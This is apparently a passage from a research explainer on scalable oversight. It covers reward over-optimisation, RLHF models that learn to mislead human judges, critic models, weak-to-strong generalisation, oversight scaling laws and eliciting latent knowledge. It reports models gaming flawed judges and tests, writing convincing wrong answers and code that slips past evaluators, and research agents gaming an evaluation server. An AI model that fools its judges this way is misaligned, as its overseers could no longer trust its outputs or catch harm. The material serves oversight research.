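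| What the question-answerer must know | For rewards | For detecting catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the policy and its training process know (universality) | The policy chooses the action we should expect to be best | Recognises any harm the policy foresees |
| Everything the policy knows about how good its action is (informed oversight) | The same, for the actions under comparison | Recognises foreseen harm from those actions, but may not reveal unrelated dangers |
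| All the reasons for an output, as an informed person would judge them (amplified oversight) | The score an informed person would give | Recognises harm that figured in the reasons for the output |
| The facts that drive the choice | The policy gains nothing from hiding why it prefers an action, but known side effects can go unpenalised | Recognises harm that helps explain the action, but can miss harm the policy foresees and ignores |
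| Whether a specified harm occurs | A reliable veto on that harm, with no guidance on ordinary quality | Recognises that harm and no other |
| Whether an output looks good for the usual reasons (anomaly detection) | A warning that a high score may be undeserved, but no score | Can flag harm nobody thought to specify, along with harmless novelties, but misses harm that arises in the usual way |

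## What have experiments found when the judge is weaker than the model?

In theory, if the policy knows something relevant that the judge doesn't, training favours actions that the judge overrates. To test this, researchers need a judge that makes mistakes and a more reliable way to find those mistakes. They have used larger models, answer keys and software tests, which limits the experiments to tasks where somebody can already find the right answer.

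### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and defined its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between responses. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score of the policy's responses.

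The experiments used reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-$n$ sampling, which samples $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern called reward over-optimisation.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's responses have moved from the ones it gave originally. The gold score followed these curves:

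$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the score improves at first and $\beta$ how strongly it declines later. If $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$ (invented values), the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 0.8 when the proxy chooses from about 150 responses. It falls to 0.53 with 60,000 responses and returns to its starting value of zero with about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well.

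Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless for proxies of any size. The usual penalty for moving away from the original policy didn't help, and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Random errors alone would not cause this decline. If the proxy score were the gold score plus normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score would keep rising, half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues think the decline happens mainly because optimisation produces responses unlike the ones the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep rewarding length when it no longer helps.

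A policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised the same proxy about as much as one with 1.2 billion, though we might expect a more capable policy to exploit it more. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and their gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. This is some evidence that a policy's general ability matters less than one might fear. But the researchers tried only two sizes. They also say that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warn that their formulas may not hold for policies that are.

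Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable improvement depends on the amount of feedback. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, the improvement in gold score grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The reasoning is that optimising a policy resembles picking the best of many random draws, using comparisons to identify the good ones. The best of a million draws from a normal distribution isn't much better than the best of a thousand. If $K$ is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm and so multiplies the improvement by only about 1.4. Letting $K$ grow much faster than $\log M$ risks over-optimisation. The researchers tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up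 to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

Aouad and colleagues say other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. They also say researchers have reduced the problem by combining several reward models or scoring cautiously.

Both of these experiments used labels from the gold model, so they show what happens when a reward model learns imperfectly from a judge who is right by definition. The security team has a different problem, because its judge is wrong. If the judge overlooks the branch office's missing logs in every comparison, collecting a thousand times as many comparisons won't correct the error.

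### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used people as judges. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The judges didn't know whether the model they were judging had been through RLHF.

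For the passages, the training reward came from a reward model, either one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or a general one trained on preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, the researchers observed that people mostly checked code by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed what people thought of them:

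| Training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

An error rate of 58.5% on a yes-or-no question is worse than chance. After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. An incorrect program from the original model passed 58.3%, but typically would have failed the evaluator's first test. When the researchers trained on actual correctness instead, the models became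 more accurate and misled people far less.

Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Researchers had previously trained a model to write flawed code in certain circumstances, and a similar probe was nearly perfect at catching that code. On the models in this study, the probe did little better than chance.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original paper's code and found serious problems. During training, the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't work out the answer. The reward model received no passage, so it couldn't check the policy's answer, but it could still reward an argument that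 sounded good. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They repeated the training with the general reward model, giving the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In another run, they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model. The policy learned little beyond guessing, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain on the other two rewards.

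Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in the LessWrong copy of the critique. They note that popular training software often shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage on purpose because people with limited time can't check a long document either.

Withholding the passage from the reward model is a reasonable way to test whether weak answers fail, although the policy usually lacked the information too. The passage experiments therefore show that training can make guesses more persuasive, but they provide little evidence about what happens when the policy knows the truth and the judge doesn't. The 72% result can't settle that question either, because the policy and the reward model got the full passage at the same time.

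The programming result is stronger evidence. A crude judge with two simple tests led to programs that also got past people who wrote their own tests. The software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### Flaws that models detect but don't mention

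A judge who misses flaws could ask a model to point them out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques of summaries. People with these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. In summaries that someone had written to mislead, people with critiques found the intended flaw 50% more often.

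The researchers then asked whether a model's critiques convey everything it can detect. They trained the same model to write summaries, to say whether a summary has flaws and to describe a flaw. It wrote two summaries of a text, and they picked the better one in two different ways:

- by the model's own estimate of how likely each summary was to contain flaws
- by having the model critique each summary and a person judge whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was

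The estimates picked better summaries than the critiques did, so the model can detect problems that it doesn't mention in its critiques. This gap stayed about the same from the smallest models to the largest. The estimates also did better in a logic puzzle, but the critiques did better in six-digit addition and a reading test.

The gap can exist even when the model isn't withholding a fact. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model may recognise the writing style of a contractor whose summaries tend to be weak, which helps it predict flaws without identifying them. In the network example, a model might similarly rate configuration A poorly because it resembles past failures, yet be unable to name the line that redirects the logs. The team could act on the rating but would have no explanation to check.

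These models had learned only by imitating people's critiques. Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT with RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then rated critiques of it, so they knew what a good critique should mention. The critic caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's reviews to human ones 63% of the time.

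CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques contained more of them. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated as flawless. These results are an improvement in oversight, but the researchers could count a bug as caught only if a person could recognise it once someone had pointed it out.

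A weaker judge can sometimes get a model to point out errors simply by asking it to look for them. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) tested 15 language models on questions with a false premise. Most of the models rarely objected unprompted, but when told to check for errors, several found the flaw in over 70% of cases, including GPT-4.1 at 73.2%. A security team that asks only "Is this a good configuration?" may therefore not hear about many flaws the model could have pointed out.

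But a model can detect a mistake without showing it in its written reasoning, so an overseer who reads only that reasoning would not know. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted mistakes into models' written reasoning. The models sometimes reached the correct final answer anyway, without mentioning or visibly correcting the mistake. Their internal activations differed in these cases, and strengthening the relevant pattern made the models detect more errors.

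### Students that outperform their teachers

The most encouraging results come from experiments where a strong model learns from a weak one's answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a small model on correct answers to a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model consistently did better than the small one, even though it could have learned to copy the small model's mistakes.

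Their explanation is that the strong model already has most of the relevant ability. A model that can write complicated code probably has some representation of whether the code does what the user wanted. The weak labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. If this worked well enough, the security team could train a question-answerer on their own fallible judgements and get answers more accurate than those judgements.

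To measure success, the researchers trained the larger model a second time, on correct answers, as an estimate of the best it could do. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}.$$

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the larger student model reaches 80% when trained on correct answers. If the student reaches 70% when trained on the teacher's labels, the PGR is $10/20=0.5$. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. The measure becomes unstable when the teacher is almost as accurate as a student trained on correct answers. If training on correct answers gave only 62%, one extra percentage point for the student trained on the teacher's labels would raise the PGR by 0.5.

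On 22 language tasks, a student trained by a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap to GPT-4. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. But results were "particularly poor" for reward modelling, where the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people would prefer. First training the student on the responses without any labels improved these results, but they remained far from closing the gap. This is a considerable weakness because reward modelling is the task that matters most for training a policy. Burns and colleagues conclude that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

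Results also get worse as the gap between teacher and student widens. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that with image classifiers, the PGR was high when the teacher was nearly as good as the student's ceiling and fell steadily as the teacher got worse. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues from a theoretical analysis that the student's errors come mainly from the teacher's inaccuracy and poor calibration, and from training for so long that the student starts to fit the teacher's mistakes.

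Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a much larger improvement from 2026. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught a student with 4 billion on a task using chat data. Two human researchers spent seven days on four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

It's hard to know how far to trust these results. The agents could submit their results to a server for evaluation, and Anthropic reports that they gamed the measure in ways the researchers hadn't anticipated. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production". Calculating a PGR also requires correct answers, so agents can search for a good method this way only on tasks that someone can already grade, and the method then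 has to carry over to tasks that nobody can grade.

Most of these students learned from a fixed set of labels. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead studied reinforcement learning with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards that the model generated for itself. Some models still learned to reason better on new problems. In those models, training reward and performance on other tasks rose together for a long time, while models whose reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised. Llama 3.2-3B failed under all three conditions, but succeeded under all three after further training on relevant text and worked examples of reasoning. So a weak reward can be enough to bring out an ability, depending on what the model has already learned.

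There are also reasons to think people's labels would work less well than a small model's. Burns and colleagues note that a strong model has learned a lot about how people think and write, so it may imitate human errors more easily than a weak model's. They also note that their student models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks. Such text, which doesn't exist for superhuman tasks, may have made the ability unusually easy to bring out.

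### How oversight changes with the capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a more capable system. The method treats oversight as a game and gives each side an Elo rating, as in chess. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated $g$ points below the opponent wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{g/400}},$$

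which is about 9% for a gap of 400 points. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at oversight, though. In this model, a player's oversight rating rises with general ability only within a certain range. Below that range the player can't do the task at all, and above it further ability makes no difference.

The paper also considers nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. More steps make each gap smaller but add more places to fail. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the rules of the game give the overseer a 300-point advantage, and each step succeeds or fails independently. Crossing a 400-point gap in one step succeeds 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four steps, the overall chance falls to 33%. Without the advantage,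 even two steps would be worse than one, at about 6% compared with 9%.

For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for nested oversight:

| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They also vary so much between games that the security team can't predict from the capability gap alone whether its oversight will work. The rates are estimates from fitted curves, and winning one of these games is not the same as preventing a catastrophe on a real network. But even the best figure is far too low for an overseer that must catch every catastrophic action.

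### A policy that can predict the judge's errors

Weak-to-strong experiments usually only measure the student's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. They don't train a policy against the student's answers, so no policy learns where its judge goes wrong.

A question-answerer can have a high PGR and still make the errors that such a policy would exploit. Suppose the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80%, and the student question-answerer has a PGR of 0.97. The student then answers 79.4% of questions correctly, which is only 60 fewer than the ceiling on a test of 10,000. If those 60 are all the test's questions about log settings, a policy trained on the student's answers could learn to make only proposals that interfere with the logs, even though the student's accuracy on the original test would still be 79.4%.

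Gao and colleagues trained policies against a flawed judge, and the gold score fell even without deliberate manipulation. But the policies had no particular information that the judge lacked. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment comes closer to giving the model such an advantage, because the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests it had never seen. Even there, it isn't clear that the model had any way to detect that those programs were wrong.

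Researchers could run a more direct test by giving a policy one relevant fact that its judge lacks, such as which old account controls a simulated network. They could train the policy until it uses that fact, train a second policy with a judge who has it, and compare how often each policy gives away access to the account. By repeating this with larger policies and the same two judges, they could also find out whether Gao and colleagues' result for two policy sizes still holds when the policy has a fact that its judge lacks.

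## Why is it not enough to train on answers people can check?

The obvious way to get a good question-answerer is to train one on questions whose answers people can verify. The security team could take a copy of the network agent and ask it which machines are running, what a particular setting does and whether a simulated break-in set off an alert. They would reward correct answers and hope that the model also answers truthfully about things they can't check, such as whether a contractor is secretly working for the attackers.

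This plan has some merit because the model already has to work out what is happening on the network to make good proposals, and it can write English. Training only needs to connect these two abilities.

But the model could also get every training answer right by predicting what the team would say. The team picked questions it could answer, so on those questions the team's opinion matches the truth. The two differ only where the team would be wrong, and the training data contains no such questions.

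### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, analysed this problem for ARC. Latent knowledge means facts that a model uses in its own computation but does not necessarily state. Researchers often call the problem of getting a model to report them ELK. The report's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and machinery. It is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system does the job:

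1. A model called the predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches through many sequences of actions and carries out one whose predicted video looks good.

People can't follow the more complicated action sequences, one of which might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. This resembles the robot hand in front of the camera, but here the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way to predict that the camera would still show a diamond after the theft. More cameras might help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on people adding sensors faster than the system finds ways around them.

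They would rather ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" To get an answer, they attach a question-answerer, called the reporter, which can use the predictor's internal calculations. People train the reporter on scenes they understand, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious.

To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in the room, while the person might have one for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

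A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the person's. It checks the positions, finds the diamond in the robber's bag and answers no. A human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor and gives the answer a person would reach from them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
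| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a crude picture of the room | A picture with visible edges | No | No |
| A robber takes it behind a perfect picture of the room | A diamond | No | Yes |

The two reporters give different answers only when the video shows a perfect picture but the diamond is gone. People can't label that case correctly in the training data, because nobody could tell from the video that the diamond was missing.

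### Rewards and checks from a human simulator

A human simulator answers yes whenever the video would convince a person, so the system gets the same reward for fooling the camera as for keeping the diamond safe. If fooling the camera is easier, the search will tend to find ways to do that. Configuration A would keep its high score for the same reason.

In a catastrophe check, a human simulator fails to flag any danger the team would miss, such as giving a contractor access to the old maintenance account. A larger model may have more information about the account, but it will also be better at predicting the team's mistake.

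Testing the reporter on more questions that the team can answer wouldn't reveal the problem, because a human simulator answers those as well as a direct translator does.

### Which one would training find?

If the training labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them perfectly, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. Christiano fears it would produce the human simulator, for two main reasons.

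The first reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the team labels 10,000 answers and gets 100 of them wrong by assuming that a machine with no alerts is safe. A direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels, but a human simulator can predict the mistakes and agree with all 10,000, so training favours the simulator. Random errors would matter less, since a simulator couldn't predict them either.

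His other reason is that the simulator may be simpler. The network agent has probably learned a lot about how the team reacts, because the team's reactions determine its score. A human simulator can reuse this knowledge, while a direct translator needs rules for turning the agent's internal concepts into English.

Christiano and colleagues also consider the opposite argument, that a human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason, while a translator only has to locate a few concepts in calculations the predictor has already done. This is a reason to penalise complicated reporters. But as the predictor grows, translating its concepts can get harder, while simulating a person does not. For a large enough predictor, the penalty could therefore favour the simulator. A penalty on computing time has a similar problem, though they find it more promising because a translator can reuse the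 predictor's work.

### Making the honest answerer pay for itself

Earlier in 2021, Christiano had proposed a remedy for the simplicity problem. It relies on people mostly using words correctly. A model that knows what words mean already knows a lot about what people will say, so it needs less extra information to predict them.

He measured simplicity in bits, where picking out one possibility among $2^k$ takes $k$ bits. In his illustration, a model of the world takes $N$ bits, a human simulator takes 1,000 more and an honest answerer takes 10,000 more. A plain preference for simplicity would choose the simulator. Christiano's method builds both answerers in two stages:

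1. Choose the two answerers and half of the world model, leaving out how people behave. This takes $N/2+11{,}000$ bits.
2. Choose the rest of the world model on condition that the two answerers agree on a set of reliable examples. If only one in $2^{10{,}000}$ of the possible models of people would use words correctly, this condition saves 10,000 bits, and the stage takes $N/2-10{,}000$.

The total is $N+1{,}000$, the same as for the simulator alone, so the honest answerer saves as many bits as it adds. To break the tie, Christiano would add examples where people's ordinary answers are wrong and a more careful process, perhaps with AI help, has corrected them. An honest answerer gets these right, unlike a simulator of the ordinary answers. Another simulator could predict the careful process, but he hoped this would take more bits. He would also penalise an answer only if people were confident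 that another one was better, so that a mistaken label would be less likely to penalise a true answer.

Hubinger worked on this with Christiano and found many problems, which he describes in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The main one is that a dishonest model can also use the second stage to save bits. It can require its world model to predict one half of each training input from the other half, instead of requiring two answerers to agree. Very few world models can do this, so the condition saves a great many bits, and the dishonest model may be simpler than the honest one.

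Hubinger's fix makes the condition apply to every possible input, so that it doesn't depend on information in the training data. But nobody could answer every question correctly, so the honest and simulated answers should only have to agree where the simulated people would understand the question. A simple way to meet this condition is to model people who understand nothing, whom Hubinger calls "humans with rocks for brains", even though such a model wouldn't fit the training data. The condition therefore rules out much less than Christiano needed, and the honest answerer can't recover its 10,000 bits. Hubinger considers this "basically fatal" to that version of the proposal.

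### When a model has different concepts

ARC runs its research as a game. One player proposes a training method, and the other tries to describe a plausible case in which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single such case rules out the method, because ARC wants one that will still work however capable models become. In the 2021 report, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that such a solution exists.

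One proposal is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool another person who is watching. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while the observer checks only for flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. The operator knows what happened and labels the example correctly, so a reporter that simulates the observer would answer incorrectly. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks for all 100 flaws, would fit the training data and still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

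Christiano and colleagues argue that training a network to make good predictions may take much less compute than training one to explain them. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds in a particular way could take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. This is their objection to the proposal that AI assistants teach people the missing physics.

Even if people could access the predictor's model of the world, it might not represent the things they care about. The best variables for predicting the video might not include "diamond" or "robber". ARC calls the task of matching a model's concepts to ours ontology identification. In the simplest examples, the model represents the world as atoms and people think in terms of objects. Christiano and colleagues are more worried about messy cases, where the model's concepts are neither finer nor coarser than ours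 and we may not recognise them as concepts. They point out that researchers can recognise some computations inside large language models but not many others.

Translation also loses information. If the predictor tracks bacteria and people have never heard of them, an honest reporter can tell people that Alice is ill but not why. Christiano tentatively thinks this loss is acceptable, because an event people can't understand is only a problem if it has consequences they do understand, and they can ask about those.

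### A screen that goes up between two frames

People might catch a human simulator by comparing its answers in similar situations. Suppose it reports tampering when the picture in front of the camera has a visible edge, but not in an almost identical scene where the edge is hidden. This suggests it reports only what people could see.

In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for ELK proposals, and one of the winning ideas was to build a similar comparison into training by penalising a reporter if its answer changes a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. ARC's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with a robber who puts up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the room with the diamond still in it. The robber raises the screen in 1 second on the first attempt, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on. On the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames, so the camera never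 records it moving. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, so a direct translator gives almost the same answer for both. A human simulator reports the theft in the first nine attempts but answers that the diamond is safe in the tenth, and would be penalised for that change.

The counterexample is a predictor whose internal state doesn't vary smoothly with the world. It might store its information as a list of sentences. Adding the word "not" to "the diamond is in the vault" barely changes the list but greatly changes the world it describes, so a direct translator has to change its answer abruptly. The penalty could then favour the human simulator. Representing the world differently may not be enough, because small changes in the world can themselves have large effects. For example, a slight change in a ball's momentum can put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later.

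ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The prizes and honourable mentions totalled $274,000. To win, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples ARC had already listed, but it didn't have to solve the problem.

### Perhaps honesty generalises anyway

ARC's counterexamples describe ways training could go wrong, but not how often it would. Many of the machine-learning researchers Christiano has spoken to expect that sufficiently smart models will learn to report what they believe. Answering as well as possible seems more natural to learn than predicting what particular people would say, including their mistakes. The human simulator also has to keep track of who is asking and what they can see.

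Christiano suggested a way to test this in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Take a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text, and suppose the researchers training it know only English. They can check its answers about French grammar and the meanings of words using a textbook and a dictionary, but they can't check whether a sentence sounds angry or sad. The model uses tone to predict French text, so it has learned something about tone. The researchers train it to answer questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone and have bilingual people mark the answers. They can compare the results with those of a model also trained on tone.

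He expected this simple version to fail, and thought it more likely to work if the researchers also trained the model to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can tell that "*en colère* means 'angry'" doesn't answer whether the writer is angry or sad. The model would then have to tell the truth or make up something convincing, and telling the truth might be easier because it already does so about grammar. He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

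A commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%. They argued that people who train for plausible answers usually get plausible answers that aren't necessarily correct, and gave training for plausibility alone less than a 1% chance of working. Christiano replied that nobody had really tried it with strict checks, such as asking several questions about the same text and comparing the answers. He thought fewer dishonest strategies would pass as the checks got stricter. The commenter thought every degree of inaccuracy between complete honesty and consistent bluffing would still exist.

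This is partly a disagreement about what counts as success. The commenter expected honesty to generalise somewhat better in translation than elsewhere, but not completely, whereas Christiano's standard for a method that could scale indefinitely is that the answers reflect everything the model knows. He also worried that translation is too easy a test because, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, the models have already read text by people who can do the task. He suggested that a better test would be for a model to explain its play in a game like StarCraft without having read anything about the game.

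### From easy questions to hard ones

Several later experiments trained models on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes a continuing debate about how well this works. Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on easy data did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Other researchers found that hard data works better, and in one comparison the easy examples added very little.

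These results are stronger evidence about ability than about honesty. Researchers had correct answers to the hard questions, so a model that predicted what a well-informed person would say could have done just as well as one that reported its own beliefs. Testing honesty requires questions where the truth differs from what people would think.

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions of this kind in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave language models a few labelled examples of obviously true or false statements, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that has learned from the examples to label what sounds true, rather than what is true, gets the Mercury question wrong.

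The researchers repeated the test on copies of the models saved at many points during their original training. The models switched back and forth between the two ways of answering, even while their scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. In a similar test with arithmetic, a model with 32 billion parameters went from 81% to 0% and back to 81.7% within a small part of its training. Larger models generalised correctly more often, but they still switched back and forth on harder tasks. So the same examples can teach a model either rule, depending on when in its original training it sees them. These models had only learned to predict text and saw the examples in a prompt, so further training on thousands of answers might have a steadier effect.

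Other researchers have trained probes on a model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones. They usually measure success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts worked well on other simple facts but poorly on harder ones, whatever the prompt.

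Generalisation can also fail between kinds of dishonesty. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but probes trained on sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, did not work on those five. A probe trained on a type of lie where the usual expectations are reversed scored about 0.28, so it usually ranked false statements above true ones. Probes transferred better between sycophancy and the five kinds of truth in models trained only to predict text than in chat models, so chat training may make this generalisation harder.

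Honesty training has had some success with whole models. Anthropic trained models to answer honestly when a prompt encouraged them to deceive, which raised their average honesty from 27% to 52%, or to 65% when combined with prompts that encouraged honesty. The improvement is large, but even 65% is far below what the security team needs. Other researchers have trained models to admit small mistakes, hoping the models will then admit to more serious misbehaviour.

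*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging results for training on easy questions. The researchers trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, without giving it any labelled examples of malicious commands. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. Given one safe and one malicious sequence, even the better probe would rank the malicious one as safer about 13% of the time, which is too often for a catastrophe check.

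The researchers also tested the methods when something other than the truth stands out. They gave models two solutions to a maths problem and added a character who agreed with a randomly chosen one. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy, including some that use no correct answers in training. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the researchers asked the models whether political statements were factually correct, but the answers from nearly all the methods matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. We would expect a human simulator to be misled by someone's opinion in much the same way, but this doesn't show that the probes were simulating anyone.

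No method that Canavan and colleagues tried was reliable across their tests. These experiments left out some of the more promising methods, such as fine-tuning the whole model and weak-to-strong training, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. The researchers could see where the methods failed because they had the correct answers. They warn that if people used such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways nobody would notice, its failures could go undetected until something catastrophic happened.

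## Can breaking questions down or having models debate produce strong enough answers?

If training on answers people can check isn't enough, the security team could try to check more answers. Two proposals use copies of the model to help. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and passes them to models. In debate, two copies of a model argue about an answer and a judge decides which is right. With either method, a person who can only follow small steps might judge an answer that depends on thousands of them.

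### Splitting up the question

Christiano's version of amplification starts with a model, $M_0$, that can answer only simple questions, such as what one line of a settings file does. It then repeats two steps:

1. A person gets a harder question, splits it into subquestions, puts these to copies of the current model and combines the answers.
2. A new model learns to imitate the answers the person gave with this help, and it replaces the current model.

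To answer "After this change, would we still notice an intruder in every office?", the person might ask for a list of the offices and then ask about each one. To answer for the branch office, a model has to find out where that office's logs go, which depends on what particular lines of the configuration do. If every question splits into ten, one answer from $M_1$ replaces ten simple answers, one from $M_2$ replaces a hundred and one from $M_4$ replaces 10,000, though nobody deals with more than ten at once. A person who can consult $M_4$ can score a firewall configuration that they couldn't have written or checked alone.

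Mistakes can multiply in the same way. Suppose an answer is right only if all ten parts are right, and each simple answer is right 99% of the time, independently of the others. Then $M_1$ is right about 90% of the time and $M_2$ about 37%. The person also has to ask the right subquestions. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) notes that amplification relies on people to break tasks down, which may not scale to superhuman performance. If nobody thinks to ask where the logs go, all 10,000 simple answers can be correct without revealing that any logs are missing.

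### An opponent who looks for the problem

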